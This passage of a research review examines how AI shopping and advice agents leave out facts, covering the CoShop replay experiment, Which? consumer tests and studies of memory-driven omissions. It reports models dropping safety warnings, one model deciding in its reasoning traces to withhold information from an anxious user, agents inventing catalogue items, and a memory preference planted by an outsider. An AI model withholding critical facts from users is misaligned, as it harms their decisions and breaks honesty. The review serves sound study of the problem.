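The inspection cost lowered the average by 60 percentage points under the vague goal but by only 11 under the specific one. When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, the models often failed to request the package weight or the cents. Splitting a price into dollars and cents is artificial, so the researchers repeated part of the test with the price in a single field, and the models still skipped the weight.

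Some of these choices are defensible. A sensible shopper wouldn't pay $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee when choosing the better bag in the example above saves less than $3. When the goal is vague, the customer may also want something other than the lowest unit price. *Paying to Know* (2026), which proposes markets where agents pay small sums for verified product data, recommends that an agent stop buying data when the next fact is worth less than its price. An agent that follows this rule will omit facts on purpose, and it will omit the wrong ones if it misjudges what matters to the customer.

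Real costs are also far below $10. Flipkart's system makes about eight model calls per search, which cost an estimated two to three cents in total. The 29% figure therefore does not estimate how commercial assistants behave. The useful finding is that a clear goal prevented most of the effect. In the boots example, asking for "wide boots" instead of "good boots" gives the agent a reason to look up the width.

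An item's place in the search results also affects whether an AI agent inspects it. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (2026), by Wadi and Ma, also revised in October, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did, but they were less likely to inspect listings lower down the page and least likely to inspect those in the middle. A boot in the middle could therefore get a less detailed description than other boots, even if its record is just as complete.

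Auditors will miss these upstream omissions if they compare the report only with the pages the agent retrieved. A report that leaves out the coffee's weight, for example, will look accurate and complete. Auditors need the shop's full record to see that the weight is missing.

### Tests by consumer groups

Few independent organisations have tested the chatbots the public uses, and the best-known tests cover consumer advice rather than product features. Business Companion's *AI tools giving risky consumer advice, Which? finds* summarises a test published in November 2025 by Which?, a British consumer organisation. Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, and its experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity scored 71% overall, Google's AI Overviews 70%, Gemini 69%, Microsoft's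 Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%.

These scores measure quality, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that 36% of the answers were wrong. *KI-Chatbots um Rat gefragt*, an article in the German newspaper Volksstimme, presents slightly different scores from the test as percentages of correct answers, which is misleading.

Which? asked AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The real allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure. The user supplied the false figure, so the harm came from the missing correction. Volksstimme also reports that some answers omitted free alternatives to paid services.

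A later test, Which?'s *Can AI answer your money questions?* (online by July 2026), scored accuracy separately. Its researchers asked the free versions of five tools 15 personal finance questions. Gemini scored 67%, Copilot 66%, AI Overviews 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 58% each. Experts again gave the marks, out of 20 for each question. Perplexity had come first overall in the earlier test but tied for last on accuracy in this one, so a ranking based on a few dozen questions may not hold for other subjects. The results are also for services rather than named models, which makes them hard to compare with the figures for GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.6.

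The UK's consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, confirmed in March 2026 that a retailer's AI agent must follow the same rules as the retailer, according to Downes in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know about agentic AI*. Under British law, the retailer must give customers accurate prices and product details, and the information they need to make an informed decision. A retailer could therefore be at fault if its AI agent leaves out an important drawback, even if everything the agent writes is true. It is less clear who is responsible when an independent service such as ChatGPT misdescribes a product.

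### Why the same error rate can lead to different purchases

None of these audits includes a person who reads the report and buys something, and error rates alone can't show what that person would buy. In a hypothetical example, a buyer who needs a wide fit and trusts the agent is choosing among five boots that are equally good except that only C is wide. She picks at random among the boots that look best, and on average 4% of the agent's statements about width are false.

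If the agent describes C correctly but calls each of the four narrow boots wide 5% of the time, her chance of choosing C is

$$\frac{1-0.95^5}{5\times0.05}\approx 90.5\%$$

She buys the wrong boots 9.5% of the time, more than twice the error rate. She is more drawn to a boot when the agent falsely calls it wide, so she buys misdescribed boots more often than if she picked at random.

If the agent instead describes the narrow boots correctly but calls C narrow 20% of the time, the error rate is again 4%. When it makes that mistake, all five boots look alike and she has a one-in-five chance of picking C, so overall she buys the wrong pair 16% of the time.

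An auditor would record a 4% error rate in both cases. A real buyer might also doubt a claim and open the product page, or overlook the line about width. Completeness scores have the same weakness, because the experts who list the relevant features may care about different features than a particular buyer does.

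## Replacing the agent's report with complete descriptions: the CoShop experiment

Researchers can use a replay to find out what a shopper would have chosen without the faults in an agent's report. They run a whole shopping session, go back to the last step, replace the agent's report with a complete one, and have the same shopper choose again from the same items. If the shopper now picks the right item more often, the agent's report was causing some of the wrong choices.

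In June 2026, Saracay and colleagues published a replay of their CoShop test in which complete descriptions replaced the reports of five language-model agents. The change helped some of the agents' shoppers slightly. For four of the five agents, most of the missed targets occurred because the shopper had too little information about its own preferences to use the details.

### How a CoShop session works

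CoShop has 300 simulated shoppers, each standing for a real customer in the data. A hundred buy clothes from H&M, a hundred choose films from the film-rating site MovieLens, and a hundred choose books from the book-rating site Goodreads. Each catalogue holds between 26,637 and 39,050 items, with 77 possible features for clothes, 92 for films and 102 for books. Many of these features weren't in the original data. For H&M, the researchers had a vision model describe each product photo, then used a program to pick out details such as puff sleeves.

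In a conversation of up to five turns, the agent can ask up to 20 questions, show ten items and retrieve 50 from the catalogue. It can then retrieve up to 250 in a longer search, and it ranks the best five of these. Because the agent chooses the five items before it writes the report, the researchers can later change the text without changing the items.

The CoShop agent has each item's full catalogue record while it writes, unlike the agents that overlooked the weight of a bag of coffee, which had never looked it up. It has nothing to sell, and its instructions call it an "impartial, comprehensive, and honest advisor" and ask for entries that need no further reading. Each entry is a set of labelled values, such as colour or pattern, and the examples in the instructions include a line on why the item does or doesn't fit. The instructions leave the agent some discretion by asking for feature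 values "where helpful".

The shopper is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that also served as one of the five agents. Its only inputs when it chooses are its preference state and the report. The researchers shuffle the report's five entries before the shopper gets it, so an agent can't favour an item by putting it at the top.

### How the shopper learns what it wants

Saracay and colleagues chose each shopper's starting preferences to leave it one short of what a search would need to find the target. On average, an H&M shopper starts with about four of the roughly 37 preferences that its target garment could support. Out of 88 possible preferences each, a film shopper starts with fewer than two and a book shopper with about four.

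The shopper gains further preferences only from what the agent does in the conversation. The rules depend on the type of feature, using categories that the economists Phillip Nelson (in 1970) and Michael Darby and Edi Karni (in 1973) developed to describe how buyers judge goods:

- A search feature is one on which the shopper can state a preference as soon as the agent asks, as most people can with clothing size.
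- An experience feature requires an example. The shopper can't say what neckline it wants, but it can react to a dress with a round one.
- A credence feature requires knowledge that the shopper lacks, such as how viscose differs from lyocell. The agent must explain the feature in at least a paragraph, and the explanation must cover the value that the shopper will turn out to want.

The idea that people discover preferences by looking at options predates chatbots. In *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, Pu and Chen (2008) give the example of a traveller who doesn't think to mention an airport she dislikes until a search returns a flight that connects there. Newer tests use the same idea. In *AcCoRD* (2026), which also has an agent shop for a simulated user, some preferences surface only when something triggers them.

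In CoShop, the same feature can be a search feature for one shopper and a credence feature for another. The researchers sort features with a score based on the real customer's past purchases:

$$s=\log_2\frac{p_{\text{catalogue}}}{p_{\text{user}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{catalogue}}$ is the share of catalogue items that have the same value as the target, and $p_{\text{user}}$ is the share of the customer's past purchases that have it. Suppose the target is black and 10% of the catalogue is black. If 40% of the customer's purchases were black, the score is −2. A score below −1 makes colour a search feature, on the theory that the customer has a settled taste for black. If 12% were black, the score is about −0.3, and colour is an experience feature. If 4% were black, the score is about 1.3, and colour is a credence feature. The same is true whenever the score is 1 or more, or if the customer has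 never bought anything black.

This method measures habits, which are a poor guide to knowledge. Someone who has never bought linen may still know a lot about it. The researchers name price as a typical search feature, but their formula classifies it as an experience feature for 60 of the 100 H&M shoppers and a credence feature for another 26. Most of these shoppers therefore can't state a budget when an agent asks, though most real people can.

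A small study with people supports the general idea better than it supports the formula. Saracay and colleagues asked 25 volunteers about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, a volunteer could state a preference, say that they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every volunteer asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for examples on some features and explanations on others. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The sample was young and recruited by word of mouth. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, including answers that a volunteer might have dropped in a real shop. The volunteers never chose from a report, so the study doesn't test the last stage of CoShop.

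### A sample session with a dress shopper

The paper describes one session in detail, which could run for up to ten turns instead of five. The shopper starts with four preferences: a dress, an A-line shape, no hood and no pockets. The agent, OpenAI's gpt-5.2, opens with eight numbered questions. The shopper learns from the questions about occasion and colour that it wants something casual, solid and black. The question about budget reveals no preference, because price is an experience feature for this shopper. When the agent asks about fabric, the shopper requests an explanation, reads about cotton and decides it wants cotton.

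gpt-5.2 asks 20 questions before it shows any dresses. Its descriptions mention necklines, waists, stretch and prices, from which the shopper discovers that it wants a collar, a gathered waist, no stretch and a price of $40 or less. gpt-5.2 then searches again and finds the target. By then, the shopper has 17 of its 31 possible preferences. With the same shopper, claude-sonnet-4.6 shows no dresses. It ends the conversation with a summary that lists the budget as "No strong preference", and it never finds the target.

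Saracay and colleagues write elsewhere that no agent unlocked a credence feature, but in both of these sessions an agent's explanation of fabrics unlocked one. The agents gave these explanations because the shopper asked. The five agents rarely explained anything unprompted.

On average, no agent's shoppers ended with more than 54% of their possible preferences. The agents wasted many of their chances. About a fifth of gpt-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something it had already said, and gpt-5.2 stopped after two turns in 37% of conversations. The 54% figure sounds worse than it is because the possible preferences include many that a buyer would never think to mention, such as the dress shopper's "preference" for a dress without lining or pleats.

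### What happened when the shopper read complete reports

For the replay, the researchers kept the five items and the shopper's final preferences from each session, but replaced the agent's text with descriptions that a program wrote from the catalogue, listing every feature. They then repeated the choice with these complete descriptions and the shopper's full set of preferences, as if the conversation had taught the shopper all of them.

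With complete reports alone, shoppers paired with gpt-oss-120b picked the target more often, an increase the researchers call significant. Shoppers paired with claude-sonnet-4.6 and gpt-4.1-mini improved only a little, and the researchers mention no improvement for claude-haiku-4.5 or gpt-5.2. Adding the full preferences raised accuracy further. For every agent except gpt-oss-120b, undeveloped preferences explained most of the gap between recall (how often the agent listed the target) and team accuracy (how often the shopper picked it).

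For all five agents, shoppers with complete reports and full preferences also picked the target more often than the agent had ranked it first. Even with the agents' own reports, shoppers did slightly better choosing from the text than they would have by following the ranking. Averaged over the three catalogues, gpt-4.1-mini ranked the target first in 32% of sessions, and its shoppers picked it in 36%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 15% and 19%. These reports were therefore good enough for shoppers to correct some of the agents' mistakes.

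### How many choices a better report could have changed

Because the five items stay the same, a complete report can help only when the target was among them and the shopper didn't pick it. Each catalogue has 100 shoppers, so the published percentages are also numbers of shoppers. The first number in each pair in the table is how many times the agent listed the target, and the second is how many times the shopper picked it.

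| Agent | H&M | MovieLens | Goodreads | Listed but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 32, 26 | 24, 23 | 10, 8 | 9 of 66 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 44, 33 | 20, 15 | 3, 1 | 18 of 67 |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 45, 37 | 36, 35 | 14, 11 | 12 of 95 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49, 42 | 48, 46 | 21, 20 | 10 of 118 |
| gpt-5.2 | 65, 56 | 23, 21 | 6, 6 | 11 of 94 |

The agents failed to list the target in 1,060 of 1,500 sessions. In the other 440, the shopper picked it 380 times and did not pick it 60 times. Better reports could have corrected at most those 60 choices, or 4% of the sessions.

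The "significant" rise in average accuracy for gpt-oss-120b could have been at most three percentage points, or six on H&M alone, because its shoppers missed a listed target only nine times in 300 sessions. The researchers name no statistical test and may be using "significant" in its everyday sense. If complete reports had corrected all nine choices and caused no new errors, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.004 on a sign test, which gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided from fair coin flips). If they had corrected six and caused one new error, chance would remain quite plausible (p ≈ 0.13).

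Each H&M score has a standard error of about five points, nearly as large as the gaps. These standard errors overstate the uncertainty of the replay, because it compares two choices by the same shopper from the same five items. Counting how many choices flipped in each direction would be more informative than either average.

The results for claude-haiku-4.5 fit the researchers' explanation. When the target was listed, its shoppers missed it most often, in 18 of 67 cases, and they also ended their conversations with the fewest preferences in all three catalogues. A description of every feature would be little help to a shopper that had formed preferences about so few of them.

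For gpt-5.2 on H&M, the reporting problem was much smaller than the search problem. When the agent listed the target, the shopper picked it about 86% of the time (56 out of 65) and missed it nine times. Team accuracy was 97% when the agent knew all of the shopper's preferences from the start, 84% when the shopper had to reveal them in conversation but could answer any question, and 56% under the normal rules. At least 32 of the 41 points between 97% and 56% were lost because the agent failed to list the target.

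That comparison works only for H&M. On MovieLens, gpt-5.2 reached only 31% even with every preference specified, and claude-haiku-4.5 reached 4% because it ran out of room for text in 96 of 100 sessions. gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate on films under the normal rules (46%) than with everything specified (17%), because when everything was specified it often kept trying to search after its budget had run out and never gave an answer.

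### When a near miss counts for something

A shopper who picks a dress almost identical to the target gets no credit under team accuracy. Saracay and colleagues therefore also scored each choice by its utility, on a scale up to 100. Utility is roughly the share of the target's features that the chosen item also has, with one further term for how similar the text of the two catalogue entries is.

Complete reports made little difference on this measure. The score rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of agent and catalogue and fell in the other four, for an average change of about +0.2 points. The largest rise was 1.0 point, for claude-sonnet-4.6 on Goodreads. The scores for gpt-5.2 fell by 0.4 on H&M and by 0.5 on MovieLens. Every change except the largest rise was smaller than the standard errors of the two scores compared, which range from about 0.7 to 1.4 points.

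Even random recommendations scored about 68 on H&M and 80 on MovieLens, so the scale makes differences look smaller than they are. A one-point rise on H&M is about 3% of the useful range. Two simple baselines give an idea of the noise. When the shopper read complete reports, the score for random items on H&M fell by 3.3 points, while the score for popular films on MovieLens rose by 2.9.

Shoppers who missed the target seem to have usually picked something much like it. Many real buyers would be just as happy with that item, since the target is only the last thing a customer happened to buy or like. But the measure weighs every feature equally, so a boot that was too narrow but matched the target on the other 36 of 37 features would score about 97. The utility scores show that complete reports rarely led to a very different purchase, but not whether the few remaining differences were ones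 that matter to a wearer.

### Fuller descriptions during the conversation

The researchers also made a separate substitution earlier, during the conversation. Whenever the agent showed an example item, they replaced the item's description with one that mentioned every catalogue feature. The agent then did its research and wrote its own report as usual.

This had a much larger effect than replacing the final report. For gpt-4.1-mini, averaged over the three catalogues, the share of possible preferences that shoppers formed rose from 44% to 61%, and team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 19% to 30%.

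Nearly all of the gain came from better searches. Recall for gpt-4.1-mini rose by about nine points, almost as much as team accuracy, because shoppers who knew more about what they wanted could tell the agent more. On MovieLens, for example, gpt-4.1-mini listed the target 64 times instead of 48, and shoppers picked it 63 times instead of 46. An omission in a conversation can therefore do more harm than the same omission in a report. If the agent describes a pair of boots without mentioning width, the buyer may never ask for a wide fit, and the right pair may never reach the final five.

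The agents often left such gaps. CoShop's shopper asks for more detail when an item meets all the preferences it has so far. In 35% of gpt-4.1-mini's conversations, the agent responded by repeating features it had already given. Access to the customer's purchase history didn't help. On H&M, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy was 34% with the history and 42% without it.

However, the size of the improvement depends on CoShop's generous rule that one mention of an experience feature in an example is enough to create a preference, which the shopper never forgets. Under this rule, a shopper will learn a lot from an agent that mentions everything. A person who read dozens of values for each of several dresses might take in three or four, or stop reading. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may take several steps to form and may change later. The users in *AcCoRD* are less rigid in one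 respect, because they fall back on another value when the agent can't find what they first asked for.

The invented items also come from the conversation stage. Like claude-haiku-4.5, gpt-oss-120b often showed shoppers items that weren't in the catalogue; it did so in 31% of its conversations. The agent corrected itself when the shopper told it to check the catalogue, but it had lost a chance to show a real item and so to unlock real preferences. These rates can't be used to estimate how often the final reports contain false statements, because the agent writes those with the catalogue records in front of it. The researchers don't report how many omissions or invented features the reports contained.

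### Why the order of the replays matters

The finding that preferences explain most of the gap depends partly on the order in which the researchers made their changes. Take the five boots that are alike except that only C is wide, and suppose that the agent leaves out width. A shopper needs both a preference for a wide fit and a report that mentions width, so the chances of choosing C are:

| | Agent's report, without width | Complete report |
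|---|---|---|
| Shopper has no preference on width | 20% | 20% |
| Shopper wants a wide fit | 20% | 100% |

The chance rises to 100% only if the researcher both completes the report and adds the preference. Either change alone has no effect, so whichever one the researcher makes second seems to explain the whole problem.

Saracay and colleagues completed the reports first, then added full preferences. They tested the equivalent of three of the four cells in this table, leaving out the agent's own report with full preferences. Their analysis therefore credited any benefit that required both changes to preferences. The replay with complete reports fairly measures what better text would do for shoppers who know as little as CoShop's do. It probably understates the harm a poor report does to a buyer who already knows what she wants.

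The test with fully specified preferences gives some reassuring evidence about the missing cell. On H&M, four of the five agents reached a team accuracy of 92% or more. If the shoppers chose from the agents' own reports, as the name of the measure implies, those reports can't have left out much that a well-informed reader needed. But the agents also had every preference before they wrote, so they could select the relevant features. An agent with no information about the buyer's need for a wide fit has less reason to mention width.

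### What the replay changes besides missing features

A complete report restores the features that the agent left out and removes any that it invented. It also drops the agent's emphasis, adds length and changes the format. If accuracy rises, we can't tell which of these changes was responsible, and if it stays flat, a gain and a loss may have cancelled out. For instance, the shopper might gain from seeing the width but lose the agent's explanation of why an item fits. The agent wrote that explanation after following the whole conversation, whereas the program that writes complete reports has no information about the shopper. Losing the explanation could be why gpt-5.2's utility scores fell slightly, although changes that small could equally be due to chance.

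A complete report on five films contains about 440 values. A language model like CoShop's shopper can compare them all, but a person probably wouldn't, so a report that long could help the model but overwhelm a human shopper.

The simulated shopper is also an unusually literal reader. In the dress session, gpt-5.2 described a solid black A-line item with a round neck and listed its price, but omitted that it was a dress. The shopper replied that it wasn't sure the item was a dress. Few people who had asked for a dress would have had that doubt, so the simulated shopper may be hindered by omissions that a person would fill in without noticing. Later in the session, it asked whether another dress had any stretch, "which I'd like", although its preference state recorded that it wanted none.

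Errors also arise when gpt-oss-120b identifies the features an agent's question refers to. In a check of 50 questions, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time and tended to miss features that people recognised. The dress shopper could have stated its preferred neckline when gpt-5.2 first asked, but the simulator didn't link the question to that feature. Saracay and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by making agents name the relevant catalogue column themselves. The results were far worse because agents guessed at names such as "color" when the column was called "perceived_colour_master_name". The researchers conclude that parsing errors aren't the main cause of the failures, but this test can't confirm that because the new version introduced so many errors of its own.

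Other work suggests that a model may not choose as a person would. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) had language models play shoppers using Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant at the time, and compared them with people. The models completed their tasks, but they chose different products from the people, explored more systematically and judged the results more favourably. Even when the models were free to buy nothing, they added something to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions.

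CoShop's complete reports are also better than a real shop's could be. The shopper's preferences and the complete reports come from the same records, so if the vision model mistook a gathered waist for a plain one, the shopper would want a plain waist and the report would describe one. A real buyer would see the gathered waist when the dress arrived.

### Replays that would separate the faults

Rerunning only the final choice is cheap, so researchers could make one change at a time:

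| What the shopper reads or knows | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| The agent's report again, unchanged | How often the choice varies by chance |
| The agent's report, with the shopper's full preferences | What the report costs a well-informed shopper |
| The agent's report plus the features it left out | Omission |
| The agent's report with only its false values corrected | Invented features |
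| The same facts in neutral wording, with equal space for each item | Biased emphasis |
| The complete report without features that the shopper has no preference on | Length |

The experiment has to start with the unchanged report, because some choices would change even without edits. The researchers shuffle the entries, and a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. To show an effect, an edit has to change choices more often than this.

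Adding the omitted features in the replay also makes the report longer, so researchers could compare it with a version that adds the same number of features on which the shopper has no preference. Those features can't change the shopper's ranking of the items. To study emphasis, researchers would also have to stop shuffling the entries, because shuffling removes any effect of the agent putting its favourite first. To study invented features, they could insert a single false value into an accurate report.

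Saracay and colleagues have released CoShop as a software package, which makes some of this work easier. Users can choose which model plays the shopper. The default is now claude-haiku-4.5, whereas the paper used gpt-oss-120b, so new results may not match the published ones. The package includes scripts for testing the fuller descriptions in conversation, but its list of scripts has none for the replay with complete reports, so other researchers would have to write their own.

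They would also need more data. If the 60 missed targets were divided evenly among omission, invention and emphasis, each fault would have only 20 cases across five agents and three catalogues, and some of the 60 were surely unrelated to the report. One remedy would be to include the target among the five items in every session, even when the agent had not found it. The text could then affect the choice in all 1,500 sessions instead of 440.

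## Adding or removing single facts with simulated readers

CoShop's complete reports changed the facts, the emphasis and the length all at once. A finer test changes a single fact, holds everything else fixed and looks at the reader's next decision. The effect of a fact $f$ in a report $R$ is

$$\Delta(f)=P(\text{right choice}\mid R\text{ with }f)-P(\text{right choice}\mid R\text{ without }f)$$

Kim, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Telling incomplete truths*, define a fact as critical if removing it changes a reader model's decision, according to Cahyono (2026) in *Remembered as Brief*. Whether a fact is critical therefore depends on the reader. A warning about carbon monoxide is critical for someone who would otherwise run a generator in the garage, but an electrician would make the same decision without it.

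It also depends on the other facts in the report. Take the five boots again, with a shopper who wants a wide fit and a blue pair, when only C is either wide or blue:

| What the agent includes | C's lead | Chance of choosing C |
|---|---|---|
| Width and colour | 2 points | 100% |
| Width only | 1 point | 100% |
| Colour only | 1 point | 100% |
| Neither | 0 | 20% |

Removing either fact from the complete report changes nothing, so neither counts as critical. But adding either fact to the report in the bottom row raises the chance from 20% to 100%. Removing facts one at a time can therefore make a report look more robust than it is. Averaging over the two possible orders of adding the facts gives each fact 40 points, which is fairer, but the number of orders grows quickly with the number of facts.

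Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *MED-OMIT*, applied a similar idea to summaries of doctor-patient conversations. They split each conversation into facts, found those the summary omitted, and weighted each by its importance to a simulated differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The results broadly agreed with clinical experts' judgements.

Most honesty tests do not measure omissions. *The MASK Benchmark*, which has more than 1,000 scenarios for detecting when models lie, counts lies of omission as evasion and leaves measuring them to future work. *MASK-OFF*, a workshop paper by Rahman and Moeljono (2026), does test whether models omit material facts.

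### Restoring a missing fact before the customer decides

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) put missing facts back into conversations between a customer-service agent and a customer played by GPT-4.1. The agent had the company's rules and could look up orders or bookings, while the customer could see only what the agent wrote. The researchers wanted to know why agents often did worse when they had to write private notes before each step. This requirement lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 combinations of five models and three kinds of task.

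In one task, the customer wants to return several items and cancel a garden hose from an order that hasn't shipped. The shop can cancel only whole orders. In a run without notes, GPT-4o explains this, and the customer decides to keep the order. In a run with notes, it only asks why the customer wants to cancel. The customer replies that the hose was a mistake, and so agrees to the cancellation without learning that the rest of the order will be cancelled too.

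Li and colleagues sort the information that an agent can disclose into five kinds:

- A state correction puts right something the customer has wrong, such as calling an order cancelled when it has arrived.
- An option is a choice open to the customer, such as another colour.
- A constraint is a rule that the customer probably doesn't know, like the one about whole orders.
- A consequence is what will follow from the decision, such as the size and timing of a refund.
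- Proactive retrieval is useful information that the agent looks up without being asked, such as the contents of the customer's orders.

GPT-4.1 labelled every agent message for these five kinds, and had to quote the exact words that disclosed each kind it marked as present. The researchers paired each failed run with a successful run of the same task in which the agent had written no notes. In the failed run, they selected the last message that asked the customer for a decision before the agent first changed the database. A language model rewrote that message to include whatever the successful run had disclosed and the failed run had not, and the conversation continued from there.

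Two of the other versions were controls. One made the message longer and more polite without adding facts, to test the effect of length. The other added material from the failed run's private notes, to test whether the agent had already worked out what the customer needed but hadn't shared it. A fourth version added material from the notes of a successful run.

| What the rewritten message added | First change corrected | Whole task rescued |
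|---|---|---|
| Padding only | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The failed run's notes | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| The missing facts | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Notes from a successful run | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Adding the missing facts corrected the agent's first change to the database about twice as often as adding padding did, in 56 of 477 reruns compared with 29. But it rescued hardly any more tasks, 130 of 642 compared with 122. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on retail tasks, padding rescued 26% and the missing facts only 12%. Li and colleagues attribute the weak effect on whole tasks to other mistakes the agent can still make in later steps.

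Some of the runs that padding corrected probably succeeded by luck. The researchers had selected runs that failed, and a simulated customer's replies vary, so some would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. They report a 0% success rate for the unchanged message, but that follows from selecting failures. Rerunning the conversation from that message would have shown how much luck contributes.

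The failed runs' notes did no better than padding, and the published examples suggest why. In the garden-hose run, the quoted notes list the orders and the details to confirm, but not the rule about whole orders. In another run, the customer wants to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of hiking boots, all from the same order. The shop will process a return or an exchange for an order, but not both. The agent's notes say that all three items are from one order, but they also omit the rule. In these cases the agent seems to have overlooked the rule, so publishing its notes could not have helped.

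The experiment doesn't show whether the facts worked by changing the customer's mind, because the agent also reads the added rule and might correct its own action even if the customer gives the same reply. Notes from a successful run may even remind the agent of the right plan. To isolate the customer's decision, researchers would have to score the customer's next reply or hide the added sentence from the agent.

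Failed runs were most often missing state corrections and constraints, and least often missing options. A shopping agent may have the same weakness if it lists five pairs of boots but doesn't mention that the sale pair can't be returned.

### How a preference for short answers removes warnings

Cahyono studied a different cause of omissions, the notes that an assistant keeps about its user between conversations. The RememberedAs test has 100 everyday decisions in areas such as health, money, law and safety. Each comes with a few facts about the user, a question, and two or three critical items, which are information that could change the decision or protect the user. The question and the facts stay the same while one line of the assistant's memory changes.

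In one scenario, the user has a petrol generator and an attached garage, and asks where to set the generator up out of the rain. With nothing else in memory, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 333 words and began by warning against running the generator indoors or in the garage. When its memory also included "Prefers short, simple answers", it wrote 23 words, which still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house but no longer mentioned carbon monoxide.

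That one line made all five models omit critical items more often. The share of answers missing at least one rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 9% to 27% for GLM-5.3 Flash, from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of the answers with a missing item did not indicate that anything was missing. A preference that an outsider planted in the memory had an even larger effect on some models.

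Users who ask for short answers can expect some omissions, and shorter length accounts for most of the effect. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Across several kinds of memory about the user's preferences and anxieties, the five models' answers missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than without such memory, but only three points more often when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. The models also cut optional details more heavily than critical ones. The share of critical items that Gemini included fell from 88% to 70%, while the share of optional items fell from 45% to 23%.

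In some cases, though, a model withheld information because of its description of the user. When DeepSeek's memory described an anxious user who was not good with numbers, 78% of its reasoning traces included a decision to leave something out for that reason. One such user was about to finish buying a house near a river. DeepSeek planned to avoid numbers, and its answer didn't mention that flood insurance usually takes 30 days to start.

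Twenty of the decisions depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two small children. With neutral memory, the models almost always set out the trade-off. With the preference for short answers, Gemini instead picked an option in 38% of its answers, DeepSeek in 33% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. Such answers combine omission with biased emphasis, because the reader gets one option and at most the arguments for it.

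Two language models judged the answers, and an item counted as missing only if both marked it absent. They agreed on 82% of items. Marking items one by one is sensible, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found that judges catch omissions better when they give a separate verdict on each fact from a list. The list of critical items is less well supported, because no doctors, lawyers or other experts confirmed that the items were critical. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the scenarios, GPT-6.1 Terra checked them and Cahyono reviewed them. All five models tested were inexpensive, so the results may not hold for the strongest assistants.

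### Asking for disclosure, or listing the essential points first

The simplest remedy is to ask for the missing information. Li and colleagues added an instruction telling the agent to disclose as much as possible about the current state of the database and any changes to it. For agents that had to write notes, the instruction raised the success rate from 52.3% to 57.6% with GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% with DeepSeek-V3.1. Without notes or the instruction, the same agents had scored 57.8% and 64.7%, so the instruction recovered almost all of the loss from writing notes for GPT-4o and more than half for DeepSeek. Without notes, the instruction added 2.8 points for GPT-4o and almost nothing for DeepSeek.

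An agent helping someone compare products needs to select the facts that matter, which is harder than adding more of them. Including "as much as possible" could produce a report with 180 feature values, and even true facts can mislead. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models questions with hints that were true but misleading. Accuracy fell by 25% on average, and the models chose the answer that the hint favoured up to 77% of the time.

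Cahyono compared two ways of getting an assistant to do this. One is a short system instruction to keep anything that bears on the user's choice, safety, finances or legal standing, however much the model simplifies, and to add a line disclosing any cuts.

The other is a two-stage answer. In the first stage, the model sees only the question and the facts about the user's situation, and lists one to three points that the user must know. In the second, it also sees the user's preferences and writes a short answer that must include those points. The preference for brevity can then affect the wording but not which points the model lists as essential. This requires one extra call to the model.

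Cahyono tested both remedies in a harder case than one with a single stored preference. The memory described an anxious user who liked short answers, and the user also asked the assistant to keep its answer simple. The table shows the share of answers that left out a critical item.

| Model | Neutral memory | No remedy | One-line instruction | Two-stage answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
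| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

The two-stage answer restored more than the instruction did for every model, although the difference for Haiku was too small to be reliable. No model returned to the rate it had with neutral memory. A critical item can still be left out if the model doesn't list it in the first stage or drops it in the second.

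With no remedy, between 18% and 54% of all answers had a critical gap and did not mention it. The instruction reduced this to between 2% and 8%, and the two-stage answer reduced it to 5% or less. The improvement is less useful than it appears, because the second stage requires the model to end every answer with a line saying that more details are available. That line is nearly automatic, and it is the same whether the missing detail is trivial or could save a life. The two judges also agreed poorly on whether an answer had signalled an omission.

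The two-stage answer also made some models less likely to choose for the user. On the 20 decisions that depend on priorities, the share of answers that picked an option without stating the trade-off fell from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 40% to zero for Haiku. It stayed at 15% for GLM.

A shopping agent could use the same method by listing the features that separate the five items for this buyer before considering the report's length. It would still need to know or guess that her feet are wide. Cahyono's models had the relevant facts about the user, but CoShop's agents often ended the conversation without discovering them.

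### Omissions that did not change the reader's plan

Cahyono also tested whether the omissions led to worse decisions, and found little sign that they did. GPT-6 Luna played the user, reading the user's situation, the question and the assistant's answer, then stating a plan and how confident it was. Another model used the list of critical items to judge whether the plan was harmful or uninformed.

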